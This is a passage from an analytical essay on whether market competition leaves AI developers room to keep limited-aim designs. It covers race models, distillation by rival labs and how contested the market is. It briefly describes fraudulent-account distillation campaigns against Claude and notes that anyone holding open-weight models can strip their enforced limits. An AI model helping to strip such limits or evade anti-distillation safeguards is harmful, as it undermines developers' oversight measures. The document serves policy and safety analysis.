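A level firm that innovates and moves ahead then gains 5 in the gentle market and 9 in the fierce one, so fierce competition gives it more reason to innovate. Aghion and colleagues call this escaping competition. Fierce competition gives a firm that is behind less reason to innovate, because catching up is worth 5 in the gentle market and only 1 in the fierce one, where level firms earn little.

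When competition is weak, rival firms are level with each other much of the time, and a bit more competition pushes them to innovate. But if competition is already fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead and the other has little reason to try to catch up. Innovation should therefore rise with competition at first and then fall, which makes an inverted U on a graph.

Aghion and colleagues tested this on British listed firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and measured competition by how thin profit margins were. A successful invention can itself raise margins, so they also used changes in competition caused by policy, such as the Thatcher government's privatizations and the European single market. They found the inverted U, and it was steeper in industries whose firms had similar levels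 of technology. Aamir Hashmi (2013) repeated the test with US data and found a mildly negative relationship instead, so the inverted U may not hold generally.

Leading AI developers appear evenly matched. The leaderboard votes that Korinek and Vipra reported were close to even, and developers stay evenly matched as long as the lead keeps passing from one to another. If the British pattern holds for them, competition does the most to spur innovation among firms like these. The OECD describes the AI market as highly oligopolistic but finds that the leading firms still face high pressure.

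The ladder also shows that a closely matched developer may drop a limit mainly because of what it hopes to win. Suppose a level firm in the fierce market accepts a limit that puts it one step behind. It loses only 1 in current profit, since it was earning almost nothing. But its rival now earns 10, and the firm has given up its own chance to do so.

Patent counts don't distinguish between improving a product and making a different one, and a firm can escape competition by selling something different. An agent that hospitals trust to stay within its task could be such a product. Aghion and colleagues' results are a reason to expect competition to discourage limits that all of a developer's customers dislike, but a much weaker reason to expect the same for limits that some customers will pay for.

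### Agents against tools

These examples take the buyer's loss, *d*, as given. If the loss is small, even quite strong competition may leave the limit in place. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen gave reasons to expect a large loss. He compared tools, which answer questions and leave people to act, with agents, which act for themselves.

His first reason is economic. A person who has to read and approve each recommendation is slow and expensive, and becomes a bottleneck as the AI gets faster. A company that lets its AI act directly will beat one that doesn't, most obviously in areas like trading, where speed decides who gets the deal.

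Branwen's second reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can decide which data to collect, which experiment to run next and when further thought is no longer worthwhile. A system that only draws conclusions from what people give it cannot learn to make these choices well. If he is right, a developer who removes a highly capable system's freedom to act cannot expect to keep the rest of its ability.

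Part of this forecast has come true, since developers now sell agents. Bengio and colleagues list ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code as examples, and warn that people find it harder to intervene before an agent's failures cause harm. But most bounded-aim designs are not tools in Branwen's sense. The coding agent with two hours and 50 dollars can still choose which files to read and which tests to run. His argument is a strong objection to requiring a person to approve each step, but a weak one to limiting budget or scope.

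Other limits could also reduce quality more on long tasks. The quantilizer that draws from the best tenth lost 5 per cent of the value of a single page. If it lost 5 per cent at each of 20 steps in a row, and the quality of the result were the product of the quality of the steps, it would deliver about 36 per cent of the possible value. The loss on real tasks is smaller, because an agent can go back and correct a weak step. Still, buyers are likely to notice a limit more as they hand over longer jobs, and a developer that could keep the limit when its product wrote single pages may later have to drop it.

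### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) leaves out customers. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first true AI, which the researchers assume will be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

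A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Take two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Both choose the same *s*, and each wins half the time. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, two things happen:

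- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*.
- In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/2.

Neither team wants to change when the gain equals the loss, which gives

*s* = *µ* / (2*e*),

or total safety if that figure is 1 or more. With *n* teams, each would have won only one time in *n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n* and the safety level is *µ*/(*en*). Every extra team makes it less likely that a given team's carelessness will matter, so they all become more careless.

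If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and only its lead over the second team, *Δ*, matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety below *s* − *Δ*, so its expected utility would be at most *s* − *Δ*. If it holds back, its expected utility is *s*(1 − *e*). It gains nothing by overtaking if *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at *Δ*/*e*, or at 1 if *Δ*/*e* is higher than 1.

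In the remaining case, teams know only their own capability, and a team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. With two teams, *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*). The table gives the probability of disaster when enmity is 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What teams know | Two teams, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 2 | Five teams, *µ* = 2 |
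|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row, which supports the case for fewer developers, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. But a single team would choose total safety, so its probability of disaster is 0. With *µ* = 1 and no information, the probability is 50 per cent for two teams, 67 per cent for three and 80 per cent for five. The first rival adds 50 percentage points, more than the 30 added by the next three together. This supports the view that a few rivals are enough, as does the evidence from Chile's vehicle inspections, where misreporting began with the first competitor.

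Other results weaken the link between the number of teams and the danger. When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, safety depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so four teams with an enmity of 0.5 are as careful as two with an enmity of 1. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams can make the race safer. With an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the probability of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. In this case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to come first out of five.

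The public case is the closest to the market for AI models, because developers in that market can try each other's products. In that case, a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, just as a developer's room depended on *V* − *V′*. Extra teams do harm because they make it more likely that the second-place team is close behind the leader.

The model is harsher than most markets because only one team can win, and with an enmity of 1 the others get nothing. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the website LessWrong, one reader objected that developers have to be safe in some respects for their systems to work in the real world. Developers would keep those precautions however many rivals they had, but the limits at issue here are ones that buyers would rather do without.

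### Race models from 2026

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed results for different numbers of developers. Its model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Reaching the end of this period earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at one developer wipes out every developer's stake.

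A developer accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the industry's accumulated hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of what the whole industry will be worth. *N* multiplies *r* because each developer counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed creates. The second term is the value of taking the prize from somebody else. A common rule that set one pace for every developer would require a reduction of only *r*, because a delay that everyone shares changes nobody's odds.

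| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, with a head start half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |

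With one developer the formula reduces to *r*, the same as under the common rule. A first rival adds 47 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, a second adds 22 and a third adds 6. The pattern is the same in *Racing to the Precipice*, although the two models have little else in common. If a head start mattered half as much (last row), for example because customers could easily move to a later model, three developers would be slightly safer than two are now.

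These figures describe a scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent for three developers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* to fit an assumed research share of 50 per cent. Adding developers is also less harmful under the alternative assumption that each one adds a fixed amount of danger. In that case, the pressure from the contest peaks at three developers and then declines, though the total risk keeps rising up to five. The model leaves out revenue from customers, so it applies to a design limit only if the limit slows a developer down.

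*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption about resources. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Gan gives every new developer its own computing power, whereas this paper divides a fixed pool of resources among all developers. It finds that splitting the pool between more firms moves resources from safety to speed. It also finds that above a certain number of firms, developers race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

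*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a race to the bottom between only two firms. Each can release its AI now or spend a period testing it, and a firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market. If testing is accurate, both would earn more by waiting, but competition can make both release immediately. This is more likely when moving first brings a bigger advantage and when the two technologies are similar enough that both are probably safe or both unsafe.

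Choi and colleagues also found the opposite problem, in which too few firms release early. When testing is poor, a firm may hold back to learn from its rival's experience. Competition can therefore make developers more cautious, but waiting does not limit what a developer's product will eventually do.

### How developers might escape a race

In some of Choi and colleagues' cases, each firm releases early only because it expects the other to, and both would wait if each could be sure the other would. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield had emphasized this possibility in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They agreed that competition can lead developers to invest too little in safety, but argued that people can change the conditions that determine whether it does.

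Two developers can each keep or drop a costly limit. The payoffs below are invented and are for the first developer, and the second faces the same choice.

| | The other keeps its limit | The other drops its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit | 8 | 2 |
| Drop the limit | 10 | 4 |

Each developer does better by dropping the limit, whatever the other does, so both drop it and get 4, though both would prefer the 8 they would get by keeping it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone won't solve it. But suppose customers or regulators punish a developer that drops the limit while its rival keeps it, cutting its payoff from 10 to 7. Each developer then does better to keep the limit if its rival does. A developer should keep it if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

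Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely, each with a counterpart in this example. Developers can be more confident that others will cooperate. They can gain more from everyone's restraint, which raises the 8, or lose less when they alone show restraint, which raises the 2. If the 2 becomes a 3, a one-half chance that the rival shows restraint is enough. Exploiting a careful rival can become less profitable, as when the 10 fell to 7. Finally, developers can come to see a world without restraint as worse for themselves, which lowers the 4. Askell and colleagues recommend practical steps that include joint research on safety and more openness to outside oversight.

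Concentration can make it easier for developers to keep a shared limit, an effect the race models leave out. Suppose a developer thinks each of its rivals will keep the limit with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, and a single defector would ruin the agreement. With two rivals, the chance that all of them keep it is 81 per cent, above the two thirds the developer needs to keep its own limit. With four rivals, the chance is just under 66 per cent, and the developer drops its limit. So a market with three developers may be competitive enough that one would lose out by restraining itself alone, yet small enough for all three to agree.

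Gan finds that the common rule works much better if every developer follows it. If only one of three developers slows to the rule's pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if all three followed it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about setting an example, since in their model a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals may instead speed up if the prize is small compared with what each developer would be worth without it.

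The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to internal controls and outside audits. It is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit the pace of development, and Gan argues that it therefore would not slow the race. Companies that want to go further also have to consider competition law. Gan distinguishes shared safety standards from agreements on prices or output, but notes that even the accord's regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

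A shared limit on products would also have to cover any company that could take the signatories' customers, and a company that is behind has the least to lose by refusing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player race in which people chose between safe and unsafe development as they played. Falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option, though the researchers regard this result as exploratory.

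## The view that fast followers and open-weight models remove the room

Companies behind the frontier can undermine a limited design even if they never catch up. Goldstein and Salib point out that the market for frontier models is only part of the market for advanced AI. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, keep releasing models that would have led the field about six months earlier, many of them free to download. If such models determine what the leaders can charge and what their customers will tolerate, the number of leaders matters little.

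Goldstein and Salib write about monopoly and don't discuss limits on what AI systems do. But if followers quickly compete away the leaders' profits, the leaders lose the money that would pay for such limits.

### Why catching up is cheap

Their argument begins with training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Ability grows with compute according to a power law, so each further improvement takes a much larger increase in compute than the last. In terms of errors, the relationship is roughly

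error rate = *A* × *C*^(−*α*),

where *C* is compute and *A* and *α* are constants. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute, which makes *α* about 0.15. This is discouraging for a leader and convenient for a follower. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods would have an error rate only about 1.4 times as high. If the leader's model gets 10 per cent of some set of tasks wrong, the follower's gets about 14 per cent wrong.

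Methods also improve, and Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability halves every eight months. They compare GPT-4, which led the field in 2023 and cost over $100 million to train, with DeepSeek's V3, which outperformed it in late 2024 and cost just over $5 million. At the estimated rate, $100 million would have fallen only to about $16 million by then, so either costs fell faster or the two figures measure different things.

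Critics of the comparison say that the $5 million leaves out the research that made such a cheap model possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out such research too, and that anyone can now build a model like V3 for about $5 million. That is a good answer for a company that wants to copy V3, but one that wants to stay six months behind the leaders has to keep paying for new research or getting it from somebody else.

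A leader would still be safe from followers if it had something they couldn't buy, and user data was the main candidate. But Goldstein and Salib think practice environments now matter more than user data, and a follower can hire engineers to build them. In these environments, a model attempts hard problems whose answers are easy to check, and reinforcement learning strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. They allow that user data could matter again for work that is hard to simulate. A model learning to be an electrician, for example, might have to watch through a camera and direct a person's hands.

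User data can also keep customers from switching without improving the model. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, note that people cannot move the conversations and context they have built up with one AI assistant to another provider. This raises the switching cost, *s*, and gives the leader some room even when a follower's model is just as good.

### How quickly the cost falls

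A halving every eight months is slow by the standards of recent estimates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. If the leader spends *K* and the factor is *g*, matching its model *t* years later costs *K*/*g*^*t*. A follower with a budget of *B* therefore has to wait

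*t* = log(*K*/*B*) / log *g* years.

The table applies this to a model that cost $1 billion to train, with the price of compute held constant. Cheaper chips would shorten every wait.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after 6 months | Cost after 12 months | Cost after 24 months | Wait until $50 million is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | $707 million | $500 million | $250 million | 52 months |
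| Factor of 10 | $316 million | $100 million | $10 million | 16 months |
| Factor of 50 | $141 million | $20 million | $0.4 million | 9 months |

If the best guess is right, a follower can match the leader very cheaply after two years, but matching it after six months still costs almost a third of what the leader paid. For the cost to fall to a twentieth in six months, it would have to fall 400-fold a year. Goldstein and Salib's claim that an equally good model is cheap six months later therefore seems too strong if the follower relies only on better methods. A follower can reduce the cost somewhat by settling for a slightly worse model.

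Other estimates don't narrow the range much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute any model from 2023 to 2025 had used to reach each level of ability. That amount fell by a median factor of 16 a year, or 60 by a weighted average. The paper forecast a factor of about 20 for the next year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but warns that its method is quite unreliable. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, so a trend may rest on a handful of models. Some models also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, which would make followers look closer to the frontier than they are.

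A small developer also may not get the full benefit of better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it measured and extrapolated to the move to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as compute grows. In the study's experiments, as Epoch AI reports them, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the compute. In an extreme model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a developer that stops adding compute eventually stops improving, however good its algorithms become.

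If that pattern holds at the frontier, a follower with little compute will fall further behind than the table implies. But the experiments used small models, and the researchers extrapolated the results across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

Cheaper training also helps the leader, which can put the savings into a more capable model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls this the performance effect and distinguishes it from the access effect, through which more developers reach a level that only the leader had reached before. A follower's models can therefore improve without narrowing the leader's advantage.

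### Learning from the leader's outputs

Followers can get good training data from the leaders' models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a more capable one. The technique is common and often legitimate, and frontier developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the language model BERT and took 3 per cent of the compute to train, but it needed an already trained BERT to learn from.

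Training on another model's answers attracts followers because they can use one expensive answer many times. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Realtid's *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*, a Swedish article that draws on The Economist, reports another study in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it was trained on 800,000 examples from a more advanced model.

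US developers say distillation now happens on an industrial scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). Moonshot has previously denied developing its models this way. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that US security agencies called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese companies' model development.

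The accusers have an interest in this explanation because it implies that their rivals' success depends on copying. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Realtid reports that Chinese models are about three to six months behind and might be almost twice as far behind without distillation.

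A difference of that size could decide whether a developer can afford a limit. Take the earlier invented example, in which the leader's product has to cover costs of 15, switching costs the buyer 5 and a hosted open-weight model sells for 9. Suppose the leader's product gains 1.5 in value each month, so that its advantage over the open-weight model is 1.5 times the lag in months. Its room is then

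1.5 × lag − 1.

If followers are six months behind the leader, the room is 8, which is enough for the quantilizer, since using it reduces the value to buyers by 5. If distillation cuts the lag to three months, the room shrinks to 3.5, which is too little for the quantilizer.

Leaders can partly defend themselves against distillation. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it doesn't assume this will last. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays unverified reports that the restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI's models. If that is true, one leader's defences do little to preserve its room unless the other leaders' defences are equally good.

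Distillation can keep a follower's lag short but can't eliminate it. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has reportedly warned that it can bring a company close to the frontier but not necessarily past it. US developers now devote more than half of their compute to reinforcement learning and related methods, according to Realtid, and these can produce abilities that a follower can't easily extract.

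### How followers put pressure on a limited design

Followers can affect a limited design in three ways, each of which depends on different facts. First, they can hold down the leader's price, which affects a leader with an unrestricted product just as much.

Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep about 1 per cent of it as profit, much like grocery shops. If limiting its AI's aims cost such a company more than 1 per cent of its revenue, it would make a loss. They also describe a milder possibility, in which leaders earn high profits on each new model until followers catch up a few months later. A developer would then have the most room to limit its AI's aims just after a release, and would gradually lose that room.

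Followers can also offer a product without the limit, which would attract some buyers even at the leader's price. A follower's older model may be worse at most jobs, but on a job that the leader's product refuses to do, it only has to be good enough. For example, if the leader's coding agent stops when a fault lies outside its repository, a buyer who runs into this once a week could send those repairs to a follower's agent and use the leader's for the rest. Goldstein and Salib expect many customers to pay for more than one AI system anyway. The leader would then lose a few jobs instead of a whole customer, so the limit would cost it less than the formula for room suggests. The limit would also achieve less, because an unrestricted system would be doing the work that the limit was meant to rule out.

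A developer also cannot ensure that a limited open-weight model stays limited, because anyone who has the weights can alter the model or run it without the software that enforces its limits. Somebody else can host the altered version, so an unrestricted product could reach the market even if every developer released only limited ones.

Followers remove the leaders' room for designs with limited aims only if the lag is short, their models suit the same buyers, and at least some capable followers don't adopt similar limits. The estimates above make a short lag plausible, especially with distillation, but the other two conditions are less certain.

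### Buyers who need the best model

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that small developers can largely catch up, because returns to compute diminish so strongly that even companies whose compute grows exponentially faster than others' will eventually have little advantage. Fogelson and colleagues, including all three researchers, later showed that this conclusion depends on what buyers value.

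They compare two programmers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right each time. The agent's success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so this programmer will eventually see little difference between a leader's model and a follower's. The other wants to give the agent the longest job it can finish with tolerable reliability. Job length has no ceiling, so a leader that keeps increasing its compute faster than followers do can stay ahead indefinitely.

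The calculation below uses invented error rates to show how both can be right about the same models. It assumes that a job consists of independent steps and that one mistake ruins the whole job.

| | Leader now | Follower now | Leader later | Follower later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake at each step | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Success on a 10-step job | 99.0% | 98.0% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
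| Longest job with at least a 50% chance of success | 693 steps | 346 steps | 6,931 steps | 1,386 steps |

The leader's advantage shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.4 on the short job, but it grows from about 350 steps to more than 5,500 when measured by the longest job.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that followers always converge with leaders on a measure that has an upper limit. If the measure has no upper limit, then under mild conditions on how it grows, they converge only if it rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. These are long-run results, and the gap can widen for years before it closes. Leaders may also slow followers down by keeping their best methods secret. And in a contest with one winner, such as a contract for the best-performing model, a tiny lead may be worth as much as a large one.

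Followers are therefore least likely to take a leader's buyers with the longest and hardest jobs. Those buyers are also likely to lose the most from a limited design, as with the quantilizer whose small losses built up over 20 steps. Buyers with routine work would hardly notice the limit, but a follower can already meet their needs. A leader could keep its demanding customers for a while because no follower can do their work, but another frontier developer can probably do it.

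### Chips, closed weights and the law

Anyone running an open-weight model still has to pay for chips. Küsters and Kullas consider computing power the industry's worst bottleneck, and add that data centres need so much electricity that only the largest companies can reliably get it. A shortage of capacity therefore protects leaders from followers as well as from each other. The US government said in November 2026 that it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, which would leave some of the strongest followers less able to serve new customers.

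A chip shortage protects leaders best while a level of ability is new and still takes a very large model. Küsters and Kullas cite a 280-fold fall in the cost of running a GPT-3.5-level model between November 2022 and October 2024. Companies without their own chips can also rent them. A shortage may therefore delay followers without stopping them from eventually offering the same ability cheaply.

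A leading developer of open-weight models could stop publishing them. It has to pay for training, and as its models improve, it loses more revenue by letting others host them for free. Models already public would remain available but would fall further behind newer ones. Users would no longer have recent weights to modify, but a follower that sold access to a closed model would still hold prices down and could offer an unrestricted alternative.

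Governments could also exclude some followers. In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions were possible for companies whose covert distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. Public bodies could refuse to buy from certain suppliers, and copyright may burden small developers more than large ones. Küsters and Kullas cite Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, about $3,000 per work, and warn that systematic licensing could be too expensive for smaller companies. Such rules give leaders room only where governments enforce them, so a developer that sells worldwide might be able to keep a limit in one country and not in another.

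### Whether followers would adopt limits

Distillation might spread limits along with abilities. If a leading developer's agent stops at the limits of its task and reports back, a model trained on records of its work will tend to do the same. But developers choose what to train on. Alibaba researchers, for example, used GPT-4 to produce training material, then refined and scored its responses before training smaller Qwen models. A follower that scored examples by how useful they were to customers would throw out many of the refusals and unfinished jobs.

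Some limits are also outside the model and would not carry over to a follower's model. A follower might train on product pages written by a quantilizer without copying the sampling procedure that limited the quantilizer, then have its own model write a thousand drafts and keep the best. Time and budget caps would not carry over either, since a follower that copies an agent's work can set higher ones.

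Followers have mixed commercial incentives to limit their models. A follower might adopt a limit that hospitals or banks will pay for, but it has little reason to adopt one that most customers dislike, since not having that limit could be its main selling point against a better model. In the two-player race experiment, falling behind made people less careful, which tentatively supports this.

The leaders could also lose their room to limit their designs' aims even if most followers adopted limits, because one capable supplier without limits may be enough to remove it. If each of six followers were 80 per cent likely to adopt a limit, independently of the others, the chance of all six doing so would be only 26 per cent. A law that covered all of them would be more reliable than their separate decisions. Chinese developers seem to pay attention to what their government might require. According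 to one of Reuters' sources, they recently asked the industry regulator in Beijing how far they can go in collecting foreign models' outputs for training.

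## How contested the market for leading models is

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that market shares move quickly among the businesses that spend most on AI, even though there are few suppliers. Shares should move slowly if concentration protects a limited product, so a few rivals may be enough to remove that protection. Consumers are slower to leave a supplier, and companies that have built their own systems around one probably are too.

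### What it costs to enter

Training one leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost $340 million, 63 times as much as training DeepSeek's V3. US and Chinese developers paid similar prices per unit of computation, but GPT-4.5 needed about 115 times as many units. These are outsiders' estimates for models that are now old, and they exclude the cost of the research that preceded training.

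A newcomer also needs data centres, a steady supply of new models and enough cash to survive until customers arrive. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, collects published figures for two developers. OpenAI announced $122 billion of committed funding in March 2026, and Anthropic announced $65 billion in May. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, and has promised to pay at least $518 billion for infrastructure over about a decade. OpenAI reportedly expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in over the years 2026 to 2030. Some of these numbers come from press reports of private documents. Some investors also sell computing services to the developers, so part of their money comes back to them.

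Few organizations can raise such sums. According to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the five largest US technology companies made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, and forecasts put the 2026 total at $660 billion. These companies can fund entry from their other businesses, while most newcomers would depend on investors. Even OpenAI, which had planned to raise $30 billion, was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round in December 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), citing the Financial Times.

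A developer with enough money to build a model may still struggle to win customers. SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, owns so much computing power that it is Anthropic's largest supplier. But its Grok models received only 2.2 per cent of businesses' spending on tokens, the fragments of text by which developers charge for use, according to Ramp's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption*. Ramp provides company cards and bill payment to more than 85,000 businesses, and its economists track what those businesses buy.

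In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that few new companies entered the expensive end of the market. They studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. The number of companies offering closed models there stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while the number publishing open ones reached 75.

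This evidence supports the first step of the optimistic case, that frontier developers will stay few, but it gives less support to the idea that they have slack. The report *2026* (2026) by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic and OpenRouter, estimates that businesses spend $1.70 on using AI for every dollar that goes into training it. Leading developers receive 69 per cent of that spending. If they also do nearly all the training, they take in about $1.17 from businesses for each dollar of training, and they still have to pay for the chips that serve their customers.

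Anthropic's infrastructure commitments could also make competition fiercer. It either cannot cancel about 80 per cent of them or must pay for them however little capacity it uses. In the earlier example of two sellers with 30 units each, a limited product kept its customers because the other seller had no spare capacity. But a developer that has already promised to pay for capacity has a strong reason to use it to serve a rival's customers.

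### How long a developer stays ahead

The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of developers on what it calls the AI economic frontier, the best models available at each price, rose from 2 to 8 in three years. A place on the frontier usually lasts only a few months.

A developer can reach this frontier by selling the cheapest model of modest ability, so the eight developers there don't all compete for the most demanding customers. Demirer and colleagues give a better idea of who leads in ability by tracking the highest score on an index that combines eight tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each held the lead for about a year. From around April 2024, the leader changed more often, first to a Claude model and then to a Gemini model, and most of the gains in the top score were smaller.

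This limits a developer's room, because *V − V′* against the nearest frontier rival is usually small and can change sign within months. A limit that leaves the leader competitive in March may make it uncompetitive by June if a rival has released a better model. The index is a rough measure, since tests go out of date and a one-point gain may not be worth the same to buyers at every level.

Customers adopt new models quickly. In December 2025, the ten most popular models on OpenRouter accounted for about 60 per cent of use, and none of them had existed in February. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same marketplace, found that use of a new model rises fast and levels off within weeks. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025.

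But much of this turnover is between models from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and traffic to the leading OpenAI and Google models barely changed. Demirer and colleagues only looked at the 20 days before and after each release, so they would have missed slower shifts between companies. Still, the turnover of models makes their developers' positions look less secure than they are.

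The formula for room leaves out competition from a developer's own older models. Many customers kept using Claude 3.7 after Claude 4 arrived. If a developer puts a limit into its newest model, customers can stay with the older, unrestricted one until the developer withdraws it, and withdrawing it may send them elsewhere.

### Whether prices protect a margin

The OECD found that the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving each year. Developers' margins may not have fallen, because their costs fell too. A finished job does not necessarily cost customers half as much each year either, since agents, as the OECD notes, use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

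In Du's data, the prices of cheap models halved about every 13 months, while those of flagship models showed almost no trend. However, Du sorts models by price, so a flagship model that becomes cheap enough drops out of its group, and the comparison misses some of the largest cuts. Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern without that problem. Most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, and their successors often launched at the same price. In 2025, then, leading developers competed mainly by offering a better model for the same money, which fits the view that a few rivals are enough to leave no room for AI designs with limited aims.

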